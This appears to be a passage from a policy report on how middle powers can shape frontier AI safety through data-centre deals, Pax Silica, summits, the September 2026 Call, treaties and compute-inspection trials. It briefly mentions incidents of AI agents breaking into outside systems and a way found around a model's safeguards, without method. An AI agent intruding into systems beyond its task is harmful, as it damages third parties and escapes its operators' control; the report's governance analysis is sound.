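Electricity and land are less scarce but more useful for this purpose, because the host country deals with a particular company. Before approving a data centre, it can ask for computing time for its researchers or access to new models for its testing body. These demands have to be modest, because the company can still go elsewhere. The host has more power once the data centre is built, since the company cannot move it. Companies know this and will ask for long guarantees on tax and electricity before they start building.

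Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It argues that AI companies would also benefit, because computing capacity abroad would strengthen their position with the US government. But such a guarantee has a serious weakness, because a company cannot ensure that the US government will let it provide the access it promised. An access agreement signed with Anthropic in May 2026 would not have protected a foreign customer from the US order of 12 June.

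Leicht's bottleneck strategy is broader. He advises a middle power to buy only enough computing power to run crucial models at home, and not to enter a race it cannot win. He says it should find a sector outside AI that limits how much value others can get from AI. Besides chip supply, he suggests robotics in South Korea and Japan, industrial data in Israel and Singapore, and manufacturing in Germany and Japan. The government would then invest in that sector and use it to bargain for computing power, access to models and an ally's protection.

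Leicht expects this to work because AI multiplies what an economy can already do. If a model doubles the output of every factory that uses it, an ally with many factories becomes more valuable to the United States in its competition with China. One objection is that AI will also strengthen American and Chinese factories until neither country needs the ally's. Leicht replies that countries usually keep some comparative advantage, though he admits this isn't certain. He also advises governments to negotiate early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

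The strategy is about prosperity and access, so a government has to add its own safety demand, which should be small relative to what it offers. In exchange for chipmaking machines, the Netherlands might get its testing body early access to a few models, but it is unlikely to get American developers to pause training. Early access would require little of Washington and give the Dutch government information it lacks.

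### Pax Silica and the declaration of 15 November 2026

The United States is trying to organise these suppliers itself. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. By the following summer the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The European Commission joined on behalf of the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

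On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine other members: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It uses the term "super intelligence", which for some participants means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration in full.

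The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile power a military advantage or undue economic leverage over the signatories. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their own policies, and resolve to set up working groups. The US government proposes five groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

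Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration is not binding and provides no funding. Its preamble mentions mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but the declaration gives signatories no right to use a model, see test results or get notice before Washington cuts off access. Members therefore offer to cooperate on the inputs that give them bargaining power and get nothing specific in return.

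The text could also make that power harder to use, because it stresses coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "supply chain disruptions". If South Korea held back memory chips until American developers accepted outside audits, the United States could accuse it of both. A condition on a new data centre would be easier to defend, because it would not interrupt an existing supply.

The EU has been more cautious. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the agreement the week after the ceremony, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about the agreement's vague definitions, its reference to superintelligence and its possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. The Netherlands would be the most important addition because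 of ASML. Before signing, it could ask for a written commitment on access to models, though it would be easier to isolate if it held out alone than if it did so with a group.

A Pax Silica member that wants safety on the agenda can cite the founding text, reproduced in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, which recognises that trustworthy AI systems are essential to the members' security. It can also raise safety in the proposed working group on security and resilience, where governments could agree, for example, to warn each other about dangerous flaws in models. The UAE has offered a platform for verifying where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The platform would mainly reassure Washington about the UAE, but it has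 some bearing on safety because governments would need similar records if they ever agreed to limit large training runs.

China objects to the arrangement. When asked about the declaration, its foreign ministry said it opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups, according to VOA (2026). A member that also sells to China has to consider how Beijing might respond to stricter controls.

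### Withheld products, trade retaliation and lost access

A developer can respond to a country's rules by withholding its products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The decision shows that a developer may withhold a product even from a market as large as the EU's. It is weak evidence of how developers would respond to safety tests, because Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using personal data for training. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes. A government can reduce the risk of losing products by publishing its requirements early and accepting tests done in other countries, so that developers do not face a new set of tests in each market.

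The developer's home government can retaliate in other areas of trade. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which applied to large technology companies, most of them American. It did so two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and one day before the first payments were due. ECFR describes similar pressure on Britain, with the United States using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions. A safety rule is easier to defend than a tax because it raises no revenue and can apply equally to American, Chinese and domestic models. But a country that sends most of its exports to the United States, as Canada does, has much more to lose from retaliation than a developer has to lose from leaving that country's market.

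A country can also lose access without doing anything to provoke it. The US government's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

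The US government was concerned that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and foreign governments could not check either account for themselves.

The loss mattered most for cyber defence, because Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. On 26 June the US government exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic confirmed that it could again supply some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The exemption did not lift the controls on Fable 5. A foreign hospital that had been using either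 model to look for weaknesses in its network could not count on being exempted.

The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. Mayer Brown, an American law firm, explains that the US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If the customer wins, foreign users will have somewhat better protection, but Congress is considering a bill that would give the department explicit power over remote access.

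No country's AI regulation caused the June order, so avoiding conditions on developers would not have kept the models running. Governments need a fallback whether or not they set such conditions. A cyber defence agency needs an account with a second developer and an open-weight model that it can run on its own computers. Both may be American-controlled or less capable, and the open model will find fewer flaws than the best closed one. The agency can measure the difference by switching off its main model for a day and having its security team do its normal work with the fallback.

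## Summits, joint declarations and treaties

A government whose market and industries matter little to developers can still negotiate with other governments. Norway has fewer than six million people, but in September 2026 its prime minister and the president of Finland persuaded leaders from eighteen other countries and the European Commission to sign a call for control of frontier AI. The text fits on one page and is not binding. Binding agreements take years to negotiate, and they affect a developer only if its home government joins or if other governments write them into domestic law.

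### What governments can agree on

| Form of agreement | What a country must do | What it can get | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Agree on a text; have a leader or minister sign it | Attention, and wording that others may reuse | The September 2026 Call |
| Shared work programme | Name a responsible ministry; assign staff; meet regularly | Methods and information from partners | The UK–Norway statement of November 2026 |
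| Standing body | Send experts; usually help to pay for it; accept its procedures | Work that continues when ministers change | The Network; the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Treaty | Sign; ratify, often through parliament; change domestic law where necessary | Legal duties on every state that joins | The Council of Europe's AI convention |

A leader can usually sign a statement without asking parliament, and a successor can drop it just as easily. A work programme may not be much firmer. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* names the ministries that would coordinate the work and lists topics from computing infrastructure to defence. The ministers want Britain's AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share testing practices and knowledge of what advanced models can do. But they commit only to "explore" these topics, and the list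 contains no dates or budgets. The two countries could make the programme firmer by giving one official on each side a task and a deadline, such as a joint evaluation by June 2027.

A treaty creates duties for states, not directly for companies. If Norway and Kenya ratified a treaty that mandated tests before release, each would still have to pass a law requiring developers to run them, and developers could choose to stay out of both markets rather than comply.

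### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The initiative came together quickly. In mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to warnings from inside the AI industry. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad. Five days later, on 21 September, he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call at UN headquarters in New York.

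*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

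The demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. Eight of the twenty countries that signed at launch belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires providers to test the largest models. Schwab and colleagues found no binding, economy-wide duty on model providers in Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa or the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of those six countries could therefore act on their demand at home without waiting for the UN.

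The request for access to expertise is more useful to poorer signatories. Kenya can cite it when asking richer partners for computing time or direct access to a model in the next joint test. The idea of thresholds is the least developed. The Call neither specifies thresholds nor creates an agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

At launch, 22 leaders had signed, including two from Finland and one each from Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are in Asia, although The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent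 Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, so the total by the end of October was about thirty.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at launch. Britain and France may have preferred to lead their own initiatives. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chaired the G20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). France held its own meeting seven weeks later.

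Leaders from 31 countries attended a follow-up video meeting that Støre and Stubb held in late October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. They agreed that experts from interested states would look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete suggestion, a pilot in which interested countries would securely share incident reports, including near misses, as aviation authorities already do.

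Such a pilot would need no treaty. Five governments could agree to describe incidents with the OECD's criteria and to warn each other within 72 hours of confirming that an AI agent has broken into an outside system. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its Medicare statistics portal on 15 September, so if Australia had been one of the five, the other four would have heard by 18 September and could have checked their own portals for it. After six months, the five could count how many warnings had led to a fix. Each would need an official to handle the reports and a secure way to send them.

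### The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants for the French meeting, many of them by video. The participants included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six signatories as of 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September Call at its launch. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the official list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part and stressed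 that states could choose different ways to oversee models, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain and Sierra Leone also attended without signing.

The Paris text differs from the September one in its company signatories. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several of these do not train frontier models. Synthesia, for instance, makes videos with artificial presenters. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded.

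| | September Call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | About 30 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations |
| Evaluation | Mandatory tests before deployment; independent evaluators with sufficient access | A common evaluation framework; a public repository of non-sensitive results in a standard format |
| Accountability | Transparent safety protocols | Disclosure of known risks; ways to shut models down; clearer liability for large-scale harm |
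| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Early warnings; reports of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents; safe channels for whistleblowers |
| New international body | UN members to explore one | Signatories to study a mechanism for cooperation on incidents |

Libnanews notes that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked any means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. The record of earlier voluntary promises supports his view. Companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but some later did not allow it.

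One clause gives the governments more leverage than the critics suggest, because it commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Canada or Norway could recognise a standard, such as the Network's guidance on automated evaluations, and then ask OpenAI and Anthropic to show that they follow it. A company that refused would face no penalty, but it would have to explain publicly why the commitment it signed did not apply. The clause has no effect where no authority has recognised a standard, and in the EU it mostly repeats existing law.

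The promise of a repository is the easiest to check, because by November 2027 anyone will be able to see whether it exists and whether it contains results the companies had not already published. If it only collects their existing safety reports, it will fail the test in the opening section. A signatory government could set a date itself by being the first to add its own institute's results.

### Hosting a summit

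The Paris meeting of November 2026 was not part of the main series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and has a new host each time.

| Summit | Who agreed | What the host obtained | What became of the promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A leading role for its new institute, which also coordinates the International AI Safety Report | The report appears regularly; some developers did not provide models before release |
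| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU on severe risks; 16 companies on safety frameworks | A founding place in the Network | The Network works; the countries never settled common risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the United States and Britain | A private investment plan of €109 billion | The UN dialogue that participants backed met in 2026 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Large investment announcements; prominence for poorer countries' concerns | A general text with little to check |
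| Geneva, 2027 | Planned | | |

The Bletchley Declaration is still unusual because China and the United States both signed a text about dangers from frontier AI, as did Brazil and Nigeria, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI*. Britain also announced a second summit in South Korea within six months and a third in France a year after Bletchley, as Computer Weekly reported. The Korean summit took place roughly on schedule, and the French one was about three months late.

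In Seoul, governments came closest to saying when a model would be too dangerous. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out common thresholds before the next summit, but the Paris statement of February 2025 contained none. In September 2026 the signatories of the Call were still asking for an institution that would meet "when capability thresholds are crossed", without naming any thresholds.

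Other Seoul promises fared better. The companies committed to publishing frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable. By the Paris summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others had done so, but some signatories had published nothing. The Network also got started. According to the UK government, the leaders had wanted it to monitor AI harms and safety incidents as well, but so far it has published work only on testing.

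France used its turn as host mainly to promote investment. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that Macron announced the €109 billion plan there, although investors might have committed some of the money anyway. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain declined to sign the declaration because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, treated safety as one of many subjects, including jobs, sustainable development and copyright. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, drew even more countries to New Delhi with a less demanding text.

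The AI summit series has no permanent secretariat, so nobody is responsible for checking whether promises made at one summit have been kept by the next. Each host also picks the theme, and safety has become less prominent since Bletchley. Switzerland could address both problems in Geneva by publishing a list of earlier promises with evidence of whether each was kept, and by asking governments to agree on one threshold, such as how much help with making a biological weapon is too much for an AI model to give.

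Comparable cost figures for these summits are hard to find. A host pays for a venue, security and months of work by officials, and most of that spending goes toward prestige rather than safety. Norway and Finland brought together leaders from 31 countries by video. A small country that wants an agreement on one subject would do better to copy them and leave the large summits to governments that also want to attract investors.

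### The UN, the G20 and the Council of Europe

The UN is the only one of these forums open to almost every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with only the United States and one other country voting against. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.

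The panel released a brief on safety and loss of human control on the day the Call launched. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI safety institutes and frontier developers to contribute to the panel's work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A small institute can therefore send the panel its findings and reach governments that would not read its own reports. In the dialogue, a country can propose a specific text and look for partners.

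The General Assembly could also set up the kind of institution the Call describes. Every state has one vote there, but the Assembly cannot compel a state or a company to submit to inspection. The Security Council, which met on AI on 23 September 2026, can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The G20 has far fewer members, namely nineteen large economies, the EU and the African Union. Both AI superpowers belong to it, along with Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. Burnham intends to make AI a leading topic and promote international standards, according to Libnanews. As chair, Britain can choose the agenda, draft the texts and invite guests. Norway could ask for an invitation, while Kenya could work through the African Union.

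The G20 operates by consensus, so the United States can block any sentence it dislikes. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that President Trump vowed, two days before the Call's launch, not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The United States would probably block a demand for mandatory testing. A common format for incident reports has a better chance, because each government could still decide who must file one.

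The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India, Brazil and all African countries did not take part in the negotiations. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the treaty binds only states that ratify it.

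The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect once five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. States that took part in the negotiations can then join directly, while a state that did not, such as Kenya, would need an invitation. A state that joins must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, and must assess risks and provide remedies. These duties cover public authorities. For private companies, each state may apply the convention's rules directly or use other measures, and it may exempt activities that protect national security. The convention does not require anyone to test a frontier model before release. A country might ratify it to protect its citizens from unfair decisions by public bodies, but would gain little influence over developers.

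### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 September 2026, the day before the Call's launch, senior officials from the two countries discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns.

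Axios reported on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed, after a summit between Trump and Xi, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "super intelligence" dialogue. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments planned a further exchange by November. The agreement does not limit what either country's developers may build.

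Other countries are not part of these talks, although an incident that the United States reports to China may also affect a hospital in Nairobi. A middle power with good relations on both sides can offer a venue, as Switzerland did in 2024, or bring scientists together, as Singapore did for its *Consensus*. It can also ask the two governments to send any warning about a flaw in widely used software to the cyber agencies of other affected countries.

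### Proposals for a treaty or an agency

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but anybody with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. An AI agency would probably have to inspect computing power instead, because the large data centres that train frontier models are easier to find and count. The IAEA also had the backing of both superpowers when it began work in 1957.

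Scientists, politicians and others launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, warning that meaningful human control over AI could become increasingly difficult. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. With weeks left, governments had not agreed on any. An international ban would also need a way to detect breaches, which most national bans on AI lack.

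Some critics think such negotiations distract from quicker remedies. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. He is right about the delay, but his advice helps only governments with jurisdiction over a developer. Moldova has no comparable law to enforce against OpenAI. The EU can sign the Call and still use its AI Act.

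A more fundamental objection is that no agreement can bind frontier developers unless the United States and China join. The history of weapons treaties gives this objection considerable support. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and there is no sign that any has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines achieved far more without the United States, Russia or China, because its members had mines of their own and destroyed tens of millions of them. Countries without a frontier developer have no frontier systems to give up, so their position is closer to that of the states without nuclear weapons that voted to ban them.

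Supporters of an early start can reply that governments could prepare the rules and institutions before the great powers are ready to use them. The best precedent is the monitoring of nuclear tests. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground explosions by exchanging earthquake data, and ran several worldwide trials. When governments agreed on a complete test ban twenty years later, they already knew how to check compliance. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network is operating and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

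The comparison is limited because a seismometer in Sweden can record an explosion on another continent without anyone's permission, but a foreign government has no equivalent way to detect a training run. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would have to go inside or trust equipment installed there.

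Middle powers can rehearse such inspections, because developers are building data centres on their territory too. Norway, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates could ask one operator to take part in a trial in which inspectors use chip records and electricity consumption to estimate how much training took place over a month. The operator would then reveal the true figure. If the inspectors were wrong by a factor of ten, a treaty limit based on training compute could not yet work, and governments would learn this before spending years negotiating one. If the inspectors came close without seeing the company's code or data, the United States and China would have one less technical reason to refuse such a treaty.

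## Choosing and ordering the actions

No government has the resources to do everything described so far. Analysts still dispute whether a country without a frontier developer can change how foreign companies build their models, and which actions its government should put first depends on the answer.

### The dispute behind the ranking

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that regulation mostly cannot constrain foreign AI developers. He says that rules for foreign technology companies worked best while few politicians were paying attention, because officials could settle the details and companies could get used to complying before anyone powerful objected. He thinks this may explain the success of the GDPR. Politicians now pay attention to AI, because governments consider it strategic and Washington watches who regulates American companies. If an EU duty became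 a real burden, he expects the developer to enlist the US administration and get around it.

Leicht therefore argues that middle powers should put their national interest first and focus on how people use AI within their borders. He wants them to pay for defences against misuse, since criminals may target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare. He also wants them to have an economic strategy, because a country with no AI developer cannot tax one to support workers who lose their jobs. Finally, he worries that a government that feels threatened by AI might go to war, or cut off chip supplies to try to halt AI development.

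Events in 2026 support Leicht's view of Washington. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, even though Britain is a close ally and its testers are experienced. But defences work better when a government knows which threats to expect. British ministers could warn businesses about Mythos within days because AISI had tested it, so a country that follows Leicht's advice still has good reason to seek access to models. The advice would also change less than it seems to, since most middle powers already concentrate on deployment, as Schwab and colleagues point out.

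Supporters of coalitions, by contrast, think the gravest risks arise when companies develop models, so no amount of protection at home can remove them. One middle power is too small to make a developer change its behaviour, but a group might be large enough. LaForge and Orr's plan for joint conditions on market access is a moderate version of this approach. A paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI goes much further. As Leicht describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

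The best evidence for the moderate version is that OpenAI changed ChatGPT within about four weeks of an Italian order, and that the EU can now enforce binding duties. The main weakness of a coalition is that members can gain by leaving. Suppose six governments agree to bar an untested model, and Washington offers one of them guaranteed access and lower tariffs if it drops out. If it accepts, the other five have a smaller joint market and more reason to seek their own deals. Leicht says the Conjecture and ControlAI plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". His point about off-ramps is weaker against conditions on market access, because a government can relax a testing rule without having attacked anyone.

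The third view comes from a personal post in Forethought's newsletter. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fears that the United States will then dominate everyone else. But it is unclear whether the United States or China will build it first, so the United States needs allies. The author argues that middle powers should help it in return for continued access to frontier AI and military technology.

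The post suggests that middle powers, besides hosting data centres, adopt AI widely, so that a developer would lose more by cutting them off, and buy shares in AI companies in return for guarantees. It also says they should build a relationship with China, so that they could credibly threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking machines if the US refused them access. Later, it says, they should demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to crush other countries.

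Pax Silica is reasonable evidence that Washington values its allies' industries. The author also argues that access alone might keep middle powers prosperous. Companies that invent a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its benefits, and most of the factories and skilled workers that AI will make more productive are outside the United States.

This bargain is risky for allies because they would give their support now and receive much of their reward later, when the United States may need them less. To address this, the post proposes switches that would let allies disable American data centres, but Washington is very unlikely to accept them. The threat to turn to China is also hard to believe from Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, which rely on American protection, and the post acknowledges that the idea is far outside current politics. Even if the bargain worked, access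 to a model would not make the model safer. The post also lists a higher risk of war and more reckless competition among the drawbacks of stronger middle powers.

| View | What it assumes | What it ranks first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National interest (Leicht) | Washington will shield its developers from any costly foreign rule | Defences against misuse; economic strategy | The EU's AI Office orders a costly change and an American developer complies |
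| Coalitions | Several governments can hold to one condition under pressure | Joint market conditions; treaties | Members make separate deals with Washington |
| Support for the United States (Forethought) | Washington will need its allies for long enough to keep its side of the bargain | Access agreements; data centres; chip supply | Supportive allies lose access anyway |

The result in the last row has already happened once, when the export order of June 2026 made no exception for allies. The result in the first row is not yet known because the AI Office has had its powers for only a few months.

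A government can begin before settling the dispute, because an emergency plan, a fallback model, incident reports and a few people who understand how models behave are useful on all three views. They protect citizens, give a coalition evidence about which models to refuse, and help a negotiator judge what access is worth. The disagreement matters when choosing what to do next. Leicht's scepticism is convincing for a small state acting alone but much less so for the EU, so the choice depends on what a country has to work with.

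### Taking stock

The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 includes a readiness assessment that can serve as a checklist. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China, and divides readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators. The assessment uses 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for AI incidents. The answers place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, which are S (the highest), A, B, C and D. The report treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and gives no country an overall score.

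| Dimension | Share of assessments in the top two tiers | Most common strength | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources for governance and checks on the state's own AI (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registers, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
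| Verification and compliance | 36% | Public disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Permissions and records for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

These governments are better at taking part in standards work than at stopping a dangerous AI system, but the scoring rules exaggerate the difference. A country reaches tier A on standards if it belongs to the standards committee SC 42, has one supporting arrangement, such as a work plan, and has a national AI standard, which may be a copy of an international one. To reach tier A on deployment controls, its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with good powers but no occasion to use them would not qualify.

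A ministry outside the sample can answer the questions itself. For example, a country with an official reporting channel that nobody has used, and no legal duty to report, is in tier B for incident reporting. If parliament makes reporting a legal duty, the country stays in tier B until officials have published a record of handling a specific incident. So as well as drafting the law, the ministry should make sure that somebody can deal with the first report.

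Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and Beijing's institute for AI safety, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the programme behind the report. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the Conference. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, BSI and the safety organisation SaferAI contributed or commented. Since the researchers assessed their own country among the 24, outsiders should check China's results with particular care. The published questions and tier rules make this possible.

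The sample also includes few poorer countries, for which guidance is scarcest. Thirteen of the countries have high incomes, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the lower-middle or low-income groups. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little may look less prepared than it is. EU law counts towards the results of France, Germany and Italy, and local rules can count too. The most important limitation for choosing actions is that the assessment measures governance arrangements, not bargaining power. It has no indicator for market size or a chip industry, so a ministry has to list such assets separately.

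### What other agendas put first

Published agendas show how governments in similar positions have set their priorities. One is the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, compiled with Rwanda for the digital arm of the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries. The playbook lists four obstacles these states reported: too little money, small domestic markets, limited data and a shortage of experts. It covers skills and computing first, then the use of AI, and only then trust and international partnerships.

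On safety, IMDA suggests that a state can start with existing laws, such as those on personal data or misinformation, and add guidelines for problems specific to AI. It also recommends free testing tools. Both suggestions suit a ministry with few lawyers and testers, although the tools IMDA features are Singapore's own. The playbook came out almost two years before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so a government using it today should add an emergency plan near the top of its agenda.

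The playbook also has a good example of a country gaining influence with few resources. Slovakia presided over the OECD Council's adoption of its AI Principles in 2019 and chaired the working group that updated them in 2024. The principles, including their definition of AI, then informed the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. A country doesn't need a testing laboratory to provide a skilled chair, though other OECD members might well have agreed on much the same text under another chair.

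Southeast Asian governments have also begun with voluntary measures. ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics advises organisations that design or deploy AI, and ASEAN's safety network helps governments cooperate. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, also from 2024, gives more weight to development. Its five areas are AI's benefits, African capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. Schwab and colleagues note that many governments consider a fair share of AI's benefits, through computing, skills and AI in local languages, more pressing than safety. A test of safeguards in Swahili or Thai may therefore win more support from ministers if its data also help local developers build better products.

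*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a Clingendael Institute study commissioned by the Dutch foreign ministry, offers advice for a richer country. It compares Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore, and mainly recommends that the Netherlands follow its own interests and strengths, though it finds Singapore a compelling model for a country with limited resources. Singapore concentrates on testing and on a few sectors, such as finance and logistics.

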